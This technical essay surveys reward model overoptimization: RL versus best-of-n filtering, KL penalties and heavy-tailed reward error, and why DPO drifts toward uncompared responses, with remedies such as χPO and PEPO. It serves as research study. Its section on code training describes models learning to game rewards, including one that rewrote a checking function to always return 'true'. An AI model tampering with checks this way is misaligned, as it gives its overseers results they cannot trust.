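Jenner's example came from a December 2022 debate on the AI Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety researchers. Buck had written that reinforcement learning from human feedback didn't seem worse than prompting or filtering as a way to make a model use its capabilities helpfully. Filtering here means generating responses and keeping those that score well, as best-of-n does.

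The commenter davidad disagreed. People tend to approve of answers that look well reasoned, and in ordinary text, such answers also tend to be coherent and consistent with other information. A model trained to predict text preserves some of that correlation. According to davidad, reinforcement learning pushes the model to break the correlation, whereas filtering preserves it.

Buck replied that the optimum of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty is the original distribution reweighted towards answers the overseer likes. Such a policy doesn't generally break correlations more than best-of-n does. Buck was not fully satisfied with this reply, because it depends on the KL penalty.

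Sam Marks then described a model, worked out with Eric Neyman and Drake Thomas, in which reinforcement learning does worse. A language model has three parts, which produce scores a, b and c from normal distributions:

- The first tries to be both true and persuasive.
- The second tries to be true, with no effect on persuasiveness.
- The third tries to be persuasive, with no effect on truth.

The model gives the parts nonnegative weights α, β and γ that sum to 1. (This β is not the KL penalty.) An answer's truth is αa + βb, and its persuasiveness is αa + γc. The developer wants truth but can measure only persuasiveness.

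Suppose the three weights are equal, the standard deviations are all 1, and the average scores are 1 for the first two parts and 2 for the third. The average answer then has a persuasiveness of 1 and a truth of 0.67. Choosing the most persuasive of 36 answers raises average persuasiveness to about 2. It also raises average truth to about 1.17, because both measures include the first part's score. Reinforcement learning that can adjust only the weights puts all the weight on the third part, which also raises average persuasiveness to 2 but lowers truth to 0.

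The example depends on limiting what training can change. Paul Christiano pointed out that the trained model can't represent the distribution that filtering produces. Changing its weights means trading truth against persuasion, while filtering can improve both by drawing many samples. He added that with a KL penalty, this kind of mismatch can arise only from a limit on the model's abilities.

Marks replied that the important restriction was the fixed form of the output distribution, and doubted that a real network could closely approximate the tilted distribution. But Marks was also sceptical that the example explains overoptimization in practice, because best-of-n never overoptimizes in this model, though it does in practice.

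LawrenceC defended the KL penalty as a form of Bayesian inference. The reference policy acts as the prior, exp(r/β) as the likelihood and the tilted policy as the posterior. On this view, reinforcement learning updates the model's distribution over outputs, much as filtering does. davidad objected that training might collapse onto a narrow set of answers before the penalty took effect, and LawrenceC replied that the developer should then strengthen the penalty.

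LawrenceC also gave an example in which strengthening the penalty doesn't help much. Suppose there are a million normal sentences with rewards spread evenly from 0 to 100, and one adversarial sentence with a reward of 100,000. Keeping only sentences with rewards above 99 leaves about 10,000 normal ones, so the chance of drawing the adversarial sentence is about 1 in 10,000.

If all the sentences start out equally likely, tilting gives the adversarial sentence a probability of about 2% when β = 10,000 and 99.8% when β = 5,000. But at β = 10,000, the average reward of the normal sentences rises only from 50 to 50.08. A penalty strong enough to exclude the adversarial sentence therefore prevents almost all useful optimisation. Best-of-100 would draw that sentence only about once in 10,000 attempts and would otherwise return a sentence scoring about 99. LawrenceC noted that clipping huge rewards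 would remove the problem.

Other commenters doubted that filtering was safer at the same proxy reward. Jenner suspected that filtering seemed safe only because nobody filters strongly enough to match a trained model. Rohin Shah expected filtering to have worse problems with extreme outputs, since it must find increasingly unusual samples, while reinforcement learning can change how the model produces its answers.

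The truth-and-persuasion model shows how many samples filtering can require. If the third part's average score were 5 instead of 2, reinforcement learning would reach an average persuasiveness of 5. Only about one response in ten billion from the original model would score that high. LawrenceC made a similar point about real models. Reinforcement learning often finds sentences more than 30 nats from the base model's predictions, and best-of-n would need about 10¹³ samples to apply that much optimisation. Nobody would run best-of-n at that scale, and LawrenceC didn't think doing so would clearly be safe.

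Davidad thought extreme filtering would not necessarily harm quality, because some of the answers people approve of most are also among the most useful. Jenner replied that the simplest and most convincing answers might tend to be false. Buck concluded that the comparison depends on how the overseer's scores relate to true quality, and cited Gao and colleagues' finding that gold reward is similar when proxy reward is equal.

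That finding supports Buck's view for the models tested, but it can't settle the general question. davidad's argument is strongest when training can easily make responses more persuasive without making them more truthful. The tilting argument is strongest when the policy is flexible, the penalty is effective and no response has an enormous proxy reward.

### Heavy-tailed error

The adversarial sentence is an extreme case of a general problem. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that a KL penalty can fail when a reward model makes rare but very large errors. They write the proxy reward as true quality plus an error. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding t falls more slowly than any exponential function of t. For example, a distribution is heavy-tailed if this probability falls like 1/t³, while the normal distribution is light-tailed.

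With a heavy-tailed proxy reward, a policy can raise its average reward by as much as it likes for almost no KL. The construction is simple:

1. Choose a very high threshold t.
2. Raise the total probability of responses that score above t to c/t, for some constant c.
3. Scale down the probability of all the other responses slightly.

If the new policy gives total probability c/t to responses with proxy reward above t, those responses contribute at least (c/t)·t = c to the average proxy reward. If q is their total probability under the original policy, the KL divergence is at most about (c/t)·log(1/q). When the proxy reward has a heavy tail, log(1/q) grows more slowly than t, so the KL divergence shrinks towards zero as t increases. When the proxy reward is normally distributed, log(1/q) grows like t², so the KL divergence increases.

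Suppose q = 1/t³, the average reward starts at 0 and c = 10:

| Threshold t | Original probability above t | New probability | Gain in proxy reward | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10⁻⁹ | 1% | at least 10 | 0.15 |
| 100,000 | 10⁻¹⁵ | 0.01% | at least 10 | 0.002 |

A larger c makes the gain in proxy reward as large as desired, and a large enough t still keeps the KL close to zero. If true quality is light-tailed, its average can't rise much at such a small KL, so the policy has an enormous proxy reward but is hardly more useful than the reference policy.

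Best-of-n can't make this change with so little KL divergence, because it makes a response at most n times as likely. The first policy in the table raises a probability of one in a billion to 1%. Best-of-2 has a slightly higher KL, 0.19 nats, but can raise that probability to at most two in a billion.

The theorem proves that such policies exist, but not that PPO would find them. Other policies also have a high penalised reward, and Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that reward and KL would both grow during training, which might allow quality to grow too. When the reward is heavy-tailed, the tilting formula can't identify the best policy, because the average of exp(r/β) is infinite for every β. Z is then infinite and the penalised objective has no maximum. Real models have a finite number of possible responses because response length is limited, so their rewards have a maximum, but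 a few huge scores could have a similar effect.

The result is much better when quality and error are independent and both have light tails. The tilting weight then splits into two factors:

exp((quality + error)/β) = exp(quality/β) · exp(error/β)

Because the error is independent, the second factor doesn't affect the distribution of quality. Tilting by the proxy therefore gives the same average quality as tilting by true quality with the same β, although the error adds to the KL divergence. If quality has no upper limit, its average grows without limit as β approaches zero. Kwa and colleagues' theorem needs slightly stronger conditions than stated, because Z becomes infinite at small β if a tail falls only exponentially. Normal distributions satisfy these stronger conditions.

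Tail weight matters for filtering as well. Kwa and colleagues analyse a policy that samples from the reference policy but keeps only responses whose proxy reward exceeds a threshold. Under somewhat stronger assumptions than before, they find:

- With independent heavy-tailed error, average quality returns to the reference policy's level as the threshold rises. A very high score then nearly always comes from one huge error, which carries no information about quality.
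- With independent error whose tail is light enough, average quality grows without limit.

Best-of-n is therefore not immune to heavy-tailed error, but it needs a large n to reach the affected responses.

If the proxy reward's error is independent of quality, a method that only gives more weight to responses with higher proxy reward can't lower average quality below the reference policy's. This is because, among responses with the same error, those with higher proxy reward have higher quality. Best-of-n fell below that level in Huang and colleagues' tests with their weakest reward model, so that model's errors must have depended on quality.

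An unbiased error isn't enough to avoid this problem. Kwa and colleagues describe a case where quality has a standard normal distribution, the proxy is exact for very good and very bad responses, and middling responses have large normal errors that average to zero. As the threshold rises, nearly all the accepted responses are middling ones with lucky errors. Average quality approaches the top of the middling range, one standard deviation above the mean, and can't grow further. (Their footnote gives the limit as zero, but the accepted responses concentrate at the upper end of that range.)

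### Tests on open reward models

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the scores of two openly available reward models, a 1.4-billion-parameter OpenAssistant model based on Pythia and the 7-billion-parameter Starling. They used each model to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens, then used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat. The scores looked approximately normal for the OpenAssistant model on random tokens and for Starling on Llama's texts. An outlier made Starling's scores on random tokens ambiguous.

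Random sampling rarely reaches the far tail, so they also searched for token sequences that Starling scored highly. The best sequence scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33 for Llama's texts, and its log-probability under Llama was about −1,340. A policy that produced this sequence 1% of the time and otherwise behaved like Llama would have a KL of about 13.35 nats, but its average reward would be only about 0.02 higher than Llama's. Filtering could achieve a far larger increase with the same KL.

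These tests are reassuring about the two reward models, but the search covered only a tiny share of the possible sequences. Light-tailed rewards also suggest, but do not prove, that the errors are light-tailed.

If light-tailed, independent error can't make quality fall, the decline Gao and colleagues observed needs another explanation. Kwa and colleagues think the error depended on quality, so that optimising for high error activated features that people dislike. They also mention that OpenAI's reward models might have had heavy-tailed errors, or that a better search might find heavy tails in open reward models. Dependence is the more convincing explanation because it can also account for quality falling below its starting level under best-of-n.

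### Exploits the starting model rarely produces

Both davidad's argument and the heavy-tail construction suppose that reinforcement learning can make very rare behaviour common. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, explains that such behaviour rarely starts with zero probability, because a language model normally gives every allowed sequence some probability. But a behaviour can be so unlikely that nobody would see it in a practical number of samples. Training can make it likely enough to appear and lead the model to reuse it across prompts.

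Training on code provides the most detailed evidence. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) recorded 325 reinforcement learning runs on LeetCode programming problems, using Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters. The environments contained deliberate loopholes that let a model earn reward without solving the task. The paper defines the onset of hacking as the first training step at which at least half of the sampled responses used a loophole.

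A policy that hacked more often before training did not necessarily reach onset sooner. Some policies that rarely hacked at first found a loophole and soon exploited it often. Even with the same initial policy, onset changed with the learning rate, the order of the prompts and the number of responses sampled per prompt. Onset came earlier when more responses were sampled per prompt or when problems were ordered from easy to hard. Deng and colleagues could train for 96.6% longer before hacking became dominant by choosing a better order for the same problems.

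Best-of-n doesn't learn from earlier samples, so if an exploit has the highest proxy reward, its initial probability and n determine how often best-of-n returns it. Reinforcement learning can make an exploit more likely each time it is sampled and rewarded. The runs in *SimHack* sampled an average of about 59,000 responses each, so an exploit with a probability of one in 10,000 would appear about six times even if training never made it more likely. Best-of-64 would return the same exploit for at most 0.64% of prompts, however many prompts it answered.

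Repeated runs with identical settings also had different onsets. When Deng and colleagues used five real runs to estimate the median onset of other runs with the same settings, the average error was 23.5%. A simulator that tracked how sampled behaviours reinforced one another, trained only on ten runs of the smaller model, reduced the error to 11.3%. The path of training therefore provides information about overoptimization that the starting policy's hacking rate doesn't.

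Reinforcement learning does not always find an available exploit. *Countdown-Code* (2026) tests models on a task where they can cheat by modifying files. A 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model learned to cheat through reinforcement learning alone, and its cheating rate peaked at about 60%. A 7-billion-parameter version learned to cheat only after supervised fine-tuning had prepared it, and its rate then peaked at about 96%. The smaller model changed the target value to match an expression it could produce, while the larger one rewrote the checking function so that it always returned "true".

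A comparison of two DeepSeek models is weaker evidence. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cites a benchmark in which DeepSeek-V3 exploited the reward in 0.6% of cases and R1-Zero, a related model trained with reinforcement learning, in 13.9%. If exploits always ranked above other responses, best-of-25 sampling could have raised V3's rate to about 14% as well. The difference therefore doesn't show that reinforcement learning found behaviour that sampling would miss.

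All three comparisons use tasks where a program checks the result or a model can tamper with the check, rather than tasks scored by a learned model of human preference. They show that reinforcement learning can make a rare exploit far more common than it was before training, but they provide less evidence about exploits that would never appear in a practical number of samples.

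## Why direct preference methods overoptimize without a reward model

PPO can make a rare exploit common because the proxy keeps rewarding it. DPO never scores new responses, so it has no such signal, but its policies still drift towards responses that nobody has compared, and quality eventually falls. The DPO loss makes this possible because it barely constrains the probabilities of responses outside the dataset, and because it can keep raising the probability of the preferred response in a pair relative to the rejected one at any value of β.

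### What the loss leaves free

For each pair in the data, a direct method's loss depends on the policy only through the gap Δ, the log-ratio of the preferred response minus that of the rejected one. Rafailov and colleagues show the consequence using an example with one prompt and three possible responses. The data contain two comparisons: y₁ beat y₂ in one and lost to it in the other, and y₃ appears in neither.

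Suppose the reference policy gives y₁ and y₂ the same probability. If the gap is Δ for the first comparison, it is −Δ for the other, and the DPO loss adds up to

−log σ(βΔ) − log σ(−βΔ)

This loss is lowest at Δ = 0, where y₁ and y₂ are equally likely. The policy (0.5, 0.5, 0) meets that condition, and so does (0, 0, 1), which always returns the response that nobody judged. The log-ratios are undefined when a probability is zero, but (0.0001, 0.0001, 0.9998) has the same loss as (0.5, 0.5, 0). IPO's loss is also lowest at Δ = 0. SLiC is less restrictive, because its loss is lowest whenever βΔ lies between −1 and 1.

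The log-ratios of all possible responses to all prompts form one long vector v. Each comparison gives a row q with 1 in the place of the preferred response, −1 in the place of the rejected one and 0 everywhere else, so the gap between their log-ratios is q·v. These rows form a matrix Q. Any change u to v with Qu = 0 leaves every gap, and therefore the loss, unchanged. These changes form the null space of Q, which is enormous because there are far more possible responses than comparisons.

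Rafailov and colleagues give two conditions under which infinitely many minima of the loss put probability on responses outside the data:

- The null space contains a nonzero change that affects only responses in the data.
- Every prompt has at least one response that is not in the data.

The proof takes a policy that minimises the loss and applies a null-space change that makes at least one compared response less likely. It then moves the freed probability to unseen responses, which doesn't affect the gaps between compared responses.

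The null-space condition always holds, because lowering the log-probability of every compared response to a prompt by the same amount doesn't change the gaps between them. Rafailov and colleagues call this condition the harder one to satisfy and offer conflicting preferences as a way to satisfy it, but the conflicting labels instead give the DPO loss a minimum. If y₁ had won both comparisons, the loss would keep falling as Δ grew and would have no minimum.

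Whether training reaches these bad solutions depends partly on how the policy represents responses. In a tabular policy, each response has its own adjustable weight. A gradient step on one pair raises the weight of the preferred response, lowers that of the rejected one by the same amount and leaves the others unchanged. Training on that pair can therefore only make the preferred response more likely, and the unseen responses keep their proportions relative to one another. In a language model, responses share parameters, so changing the network to favour one response alters the probabilities of many others, and nothing in the loss corrects those side effects when they are bad.

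### A tree with one preference pair

Rafailov and colleagues built a toy version of text generation to see how training moves probability among sequences in a network with shared weights. The policy, a small recurrent network that uses the same weights at every step, makes three choices in a row, each from three options, so it can produce 27 sequences. They first trained it to imitate three sequences, then on a single preference between two of those. For the preference training, they tried DPO, IPO and SLiC, each with β at 0.01, 0.1 and 0.5.

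All three methods moved a substantial share of the probability to sequences outside the preference data, mostly to a few of them. The compared sequences, including the preferred one, could lose much of their probability. The trends were similar at every β. DPO's results were noisy, and in one run the preferred sequence kept much of its probability. Such variation would be expected if many policies have the same loss and chance determines which one training reaches.

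Rafailov and colleagues deliberately exaggerated the shortage of data by using a single pair. None of the sequences is truly better than another, so the experiment shows that the policy drifts but not that the drift is harmful. Some drift may even be necessary, because the best policy may produce responses that the dataset doesn't contain.

Rafailov and colleagues also suggest why drift might favour some unseen text over the rest. In the formula for q that Shi and colleagues use, a token's value depends on the values of all possible next tokens, including those that don't appear in any preference pair. When β is small, the result is close to the largest of these values, so one badly overrated continuation can make the token before it more likely. The tree experiment didn't test this interpretation of DPO's mathematics.

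### Why the built-in penalty misses the drift

The DPO loss comes from an objective with a KL penalty, but this does not ensure that the loss prevents the drift. Near the reference policy, the term in Δ² acts as the penalty. If the reference policy generated both responses in each pair independently, the average of Δ² is twice the variance of the log-ratio across its responses. An equal fall in the log-probability of every compared response leaves this variance unchanged, so the term does not penalize it.

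Suppose the reference policy assigns the compared responses a total probability of 99.99%, and training reduces each response's probability by the same factor until the total is 1%. The Δ² term is zero, but the KL divergence is about 9 nats.

In an example with four responses, Nguyen and colleagues compared the gradient of the squared term with the gradient of the true KL divergence. The two gradients pointed in nearly the same direction when β was large. As β became small, their agreement fell quickly and could turn negative, in which case reducing the squared term would increase the divergence.

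### Gaps that grow without limit

*A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024), which introduced IPO, describes a problem with responses that are in the data. If labellers always choose the same response in a pair, the Bradley–Terry model requires an infinite difference in reward to give that response a 100% chance of winning. DPO's loss for the pair, −log σ(βΔ), therefore keeps falling as the gap Δ grows. With β = 0.1, the loss is 0.31 at a gap of 10 nats, 0.0067 at 50 and 0.00005 at 100. A larger β reduces the gap needed to reach a given loss, but at every β the optimal policy gives the rejected response zero probability.

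If labellers were split 80–20 on a pair, the loss would be lowest at a gap of log 4 / β, or about 1.39/β, and β would control the policy again. But if each pair has only one label, every choice looks unanimous. Even with three independent labels, a response that people prefer 80% of the time wins all three 51% of the time.

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues tested this with three options. They compared each pair once, and the results were consistent with a single ranking. DPO put all the probability on the top option at every penalty strength they tried, whereas IPO kept the probability spread out when the penalty was strong. Real DPO runs stop far short of infinite gaps because the updates shrink as the gap grows.

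IPO's loss, by contrast, is lowest at a gap of 1/β. With two responses, a uniform reference policy and a unanimous preference, IPO gives the preferred response a probability of 73% when β = 1 and 62% when β = 2, whereas DPO pushes that probability toward 100% in both cases.

A finite target still does not fix how much probability unseen responses get. With β = 1 and a third response that nobody compared, IPO requires only that the preferred response be 2.72 times as likely as the rejected one. The policies (0.60, 0.22, 0.18) and (0.006, 0.002, 0.992) both satisfy this, apart from rounding. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues give a similar example in an appendix, and their proof that IPO has a unique solution assumes that the data cover every response the reference policy can produce. The target may help indirectly. Once most pairs have reached it, the updates become small and the shared weights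 stop changing, which would explain why IPO's policies stayed closer to the reference in the Pythia runs.

One of their tests seems to contradict this, because they report that IPO stays close to the reference policy on an option missing from the data while DPO does not. The dataset as printed contains only two opposite judgements of a single pair. Their policy has a separate weight for each option, so neither loss could have changed the missing option's weight. The reported result probably comes from a dataset in which that option lost a comparison.

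### What PPO gains from scoring its own responses

PPO's reward model learns from the same pairs through the same kind of loss, so it has the same two weaknesses. The data don't determine its scores for unseen responses, and unanimous labels push its rewards apart without limit. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that in practice, developers regularise the reward model enough to leave it underfitted, which keeps its rewards finite. The KL penalty can then limit how far the policy shifts towards the higher-scoring response. For example, a reward difference of 2 multiplies the odds between two responses by 7.4 when β = 1 and by 55 when β = 0.5. DPO lacks this protection because it has no separate reward model.

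PPO also samples new responses during training, and the reward model scores each one. If the policy drifts towards nonsense and the reward model gives the nonsense a low score, the next update makes it less likely. The drift lasts only where the reward model scores the new text too highly or about the same as the old. DPO doesn't score new responses, so nothing corrects a DPO policy that drifts towards the same nonsense, which appears in none of its preference pairs.

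The implicit reward can't fill this gap. By definition, it is high for any unseen response that has become more likely than it was under the reference policy, whether or not the response is good.

DPO's drift should therefore look less targeted than PPO's exploits. The noisy tree runs and the meaningless code in Xu and colleagues' experiment fit that expectation, but the growing length of DPO's responses does not. There, the policy seems to take a real pattern in the labelled pairs too far.

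### Chi-squared preference optimization

If missing comparisons cause the decline, perhaps no method that trains on a fixed dataset can avoid it. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, asked whether the data really lack the necessary information or whether DPO uses it badly. (Huang also led the later work on best-of-n and InferenceTimePessimism.) Their method, χPO, changes one function in the DPO loss. If ρ is a response's probability under the policy divided by its probability under the reference, DPO's implicit reward is β·log ρ and χPO's is

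β · (ρ + log ρ)

The extra ρ comes from adding a chi-squared penalty to the KL penalty. This term matters most for large increases in probability. Making a response 100 times as likely raises its implicit reward by 4.6β under DPO but by 103.6β under χPO, so the same difference in reward allows a much smaller increase in probability under χPO. If rewards run from 0 to 1 and β = 0.1, the ideal DPO policy can make a response up to about 22,000 times as likely, while the ideal χPO policy can make it only about 9 times as likely.

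Huang and colleagues illustrate the difference with four responses. The numbers here are for 100 preference pairs and β = 0.1. The learner knows that one of two rare responses, B and C, has a reward of 1 and the other a reward of 0. About 13% of the time, neither appears in any pair, so the data can't show which is which. Suppose the learner guesses wrong:

| Response | Reference probability | True reward | Estimated reward | DPO probability | χPO probability |
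|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 40% | 93% |
| B | 0.5% | 1 | 0 | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| C | 0.5% | 0 | 1 | 60% | 3% |
| D | 49% | 0 | 0 | 0.3% | 4% |

The average true reward is 0.26 under the reference policy, 0.20 under DPO and 0.47 under χPO. DPO scores below the reference policy because it assigns most of its probability to a response that isn't in the data. The only responses in the data, A and D, both become less likely under DPO, as compared responses often do in real DPO runs.

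Tuning accounts for part of the difference. With β near 0.22, DPO's average rises to 0.42, compared with 0.48 for χPO at its own best setting. Huang and colleagues use a more complex construction to prove that, in general, tuning β cannot fix DPO.

χPO's guarantee uses the coverage coefficient C from the analysis of best-of-n, which is the average of ρ over a comparison policy's own responses. Let ε² be the mean squared error of the estimated reward on the reference policy's responses. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average error on another policy's responses is at most √C · ε. A chi-squared penalty limits C, and therefore limits how much the reward estimate can deteriorate as the policy moves. With n preference pairs and the best β, χPO's regret against any comparison policy is at most proportional to

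√(C/n)

with a multiplier that grows exponentially with the range of the rewards. The corresponding bound for DPO depends on the worst coverage of any policy it could have learned. Good data about one good policy is enough for χPO, while DPO also needs data about every policy it might mistake for a better one.

The guarantee depends on assumptions as well as the loss. In the example with y₁, y₂ and y₃, χPO's loss is also lowest whenever y₁ and y₂ are equally likely, whatever happens to y₃. Huang and colleagues assume that the reference policy generated the responses in the data, so a response missing from a large dataset is probably rare under that policy. They also exclude policies with very large implicit rewards, so training can't make a rare response dominant. The best β depends on C, which nobody knows in advance. Without that knowledge, the bound weakens to C/√n.

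In Nguyen and colleagues' gold-model test with β = 0.01, χPO was the only earlier remedy that didn't overoptimize. This suggests that some of DPO's decline could be avoided with the same data. But χPO wasn't consistently better than DPO in other evaluations. On Anthropic's dialogue data, it won 67.2% of comparisons judged by GPT-4, against 71.1% for DPO. On AlpacaEval 2, it won 6.9%, against 5.8% for DPO.

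### Adding a supervised loss

Another remedy adds to the DPO loss a supervised term that favours policies giving high probability to responses in the data. This term directly opposes an equal fall in the probabilities of all the compared responses. In the three-response example, it breaks the tie in favour of (0.5, 0.5, 0). If such a fall were the whole problem, the supervised term should solve it.

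In Nguyen and colleagues' test, DPO with a supervised loss still overoptimized at β = 0.01. Huang and colleagues explain how the supervised term can fail. In their example with responses A to D, the learner must choose between a policy that favours B and one that favours C. B and C are equally rare in the reference policy's output, so the term gives both policies the same value and can't prevent the wrong choice. They prove that the term gives no guarantee like χPO's unless the set of possible policies is convex, meaning that it includes every mixture of two of its members. The set of policies that a neural network of fixed size can represent isn't convex.

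### PEPO and disagreement between policies

If the loss does not constrain unseen responses, policies trained on different pairs should come to favour different unseen responses, so a response that only one policy favours is suspect. PEPO (Pessimistic Ensemble based Preference Optimization) uses this idea in the ensemble of DPO policies that Barla and colleagues trained on separate subsets of the data. The policies share one frozen language model and differ only in small sets of added weights, so the ensemble needs little extra memory.

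PEPO weights each response by the lowest probability that any of its policies gives it, apart from a correction that puts the policies on a common scale. If three policies give a response 30%, 1% and 2%, its weight is 1%. If they give it 40%, 35% and 45%, its weight is 35%. To sample exactly, PEPO draws a response from one policy and accepts it with a probability equal to the lowest weight divided by that policy's own weight. This takes longer when the policies disagree, so the main experiments approximated it by applying the lowest-probability rule token by token.

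PEPO's win rate on AlpacaEval 2 levelled off, while DPO's rose and then fell, which fits the idea that much of DPO's drift is arbitrary. Another possible reason is that each PEPO policy saw only a half or a third of the pairs in an epoch, so it may have moved more slowly, and the decline might have appeared later. The policies also share a starting model and a loss, so taking the minimum can't remove a behaviour that all of them learn.

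Barla and colleagues also compared each method at its best epoch, by win rate against the starting model:

| Model | PEPO | χPO | DPO with supervised loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76.1% | 70.7% | 69.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 87.2% | 82.8% | 72.4% |

These are peak win rates, so they don't measure resistance to overoptimization. The comparison also puts χPO at a disadvantage because several other language models, including GPT-4, wrote the responses in UltraFeedback. That breaks the assumption that the data came from the reference policy.

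Barla and colleagues tested the effect of that assumption in a small simulation with three possible responses, the best of which made up 93% of the data. χPO and PEPO both outperformed DPO when the reference policy matched the data. The researchers then changed the reference policy to give the best response a probability of only 0.025%. χPO treated that response as uncertain, despite the plentiful data about it, and chose a worse one, while PEPO still found the best response. A response is therefore safe to favour when the data cover it well, and closeness to the reference policy is a good guide to coverage only if that policy produced the data.

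PEPO has a coverage guarantee like χPO's, but it doesn't require knowing who wrote the data. The proof covers only finite tables of prompts and responses, and the bound grows with the number of prompts times the square of the number of responses. That product is enormous for real text, so the evidence that PEPO works on language models comes from the experiments.

### Overfitting or overoptimization

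One objection is that this is ordinary overfitting. *Generalized Preference Optimization* describes direct methods as replacing reinforcement learning from human feedback with a supervised learning problem, and supervised models often get worse when they fit their training data too closely. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues call DPO's growing gaps "overfitting", and the term fits because DPO treats a single label as a certainty. Rafailov and colleagues call reward hacking "not well-defined" for direct methods, even though their title refers to reward model overoptimization.

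Huang and colleagues reply that overoptimization is a "causal or counterfactual" problem. An overfitted classifier does badly on new examples of the kind it trained on, so its loss on held-out examples is high. A language model, however, generates its own responses, and held-out pairs contain little evidence about how good those new responses are. It can therefore rank the pairs well and still generate bad responses.

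The DPO baseline runs that Barla and colleagues trained for PEPO support this distinction, because higher validation losses accompanied better win rates. If overfitting were the only problem, the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss should have been close to the best. Memorisation also cannot explain the decline in the Pythia runs, which began within the first epoch.

The term "overoptimization" is reasonable if the training loss counts as the proxy, since DPO can keep lowering that loss while quality falls. "Reward hacking" fits less well because it suggests that the policy has found flaws in a separate scorer. The right remedy also depends on the cause. Collecting more labels for the same pairs would shrink DPO's inflated gaps but would provide no information about responses that nobody has compared. In *Design Considerations in Offline Preference-based RL*, Agarwal, Dann and Marinov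 analyse how the loss function and the policy that generates the data both affect the quality of the result.
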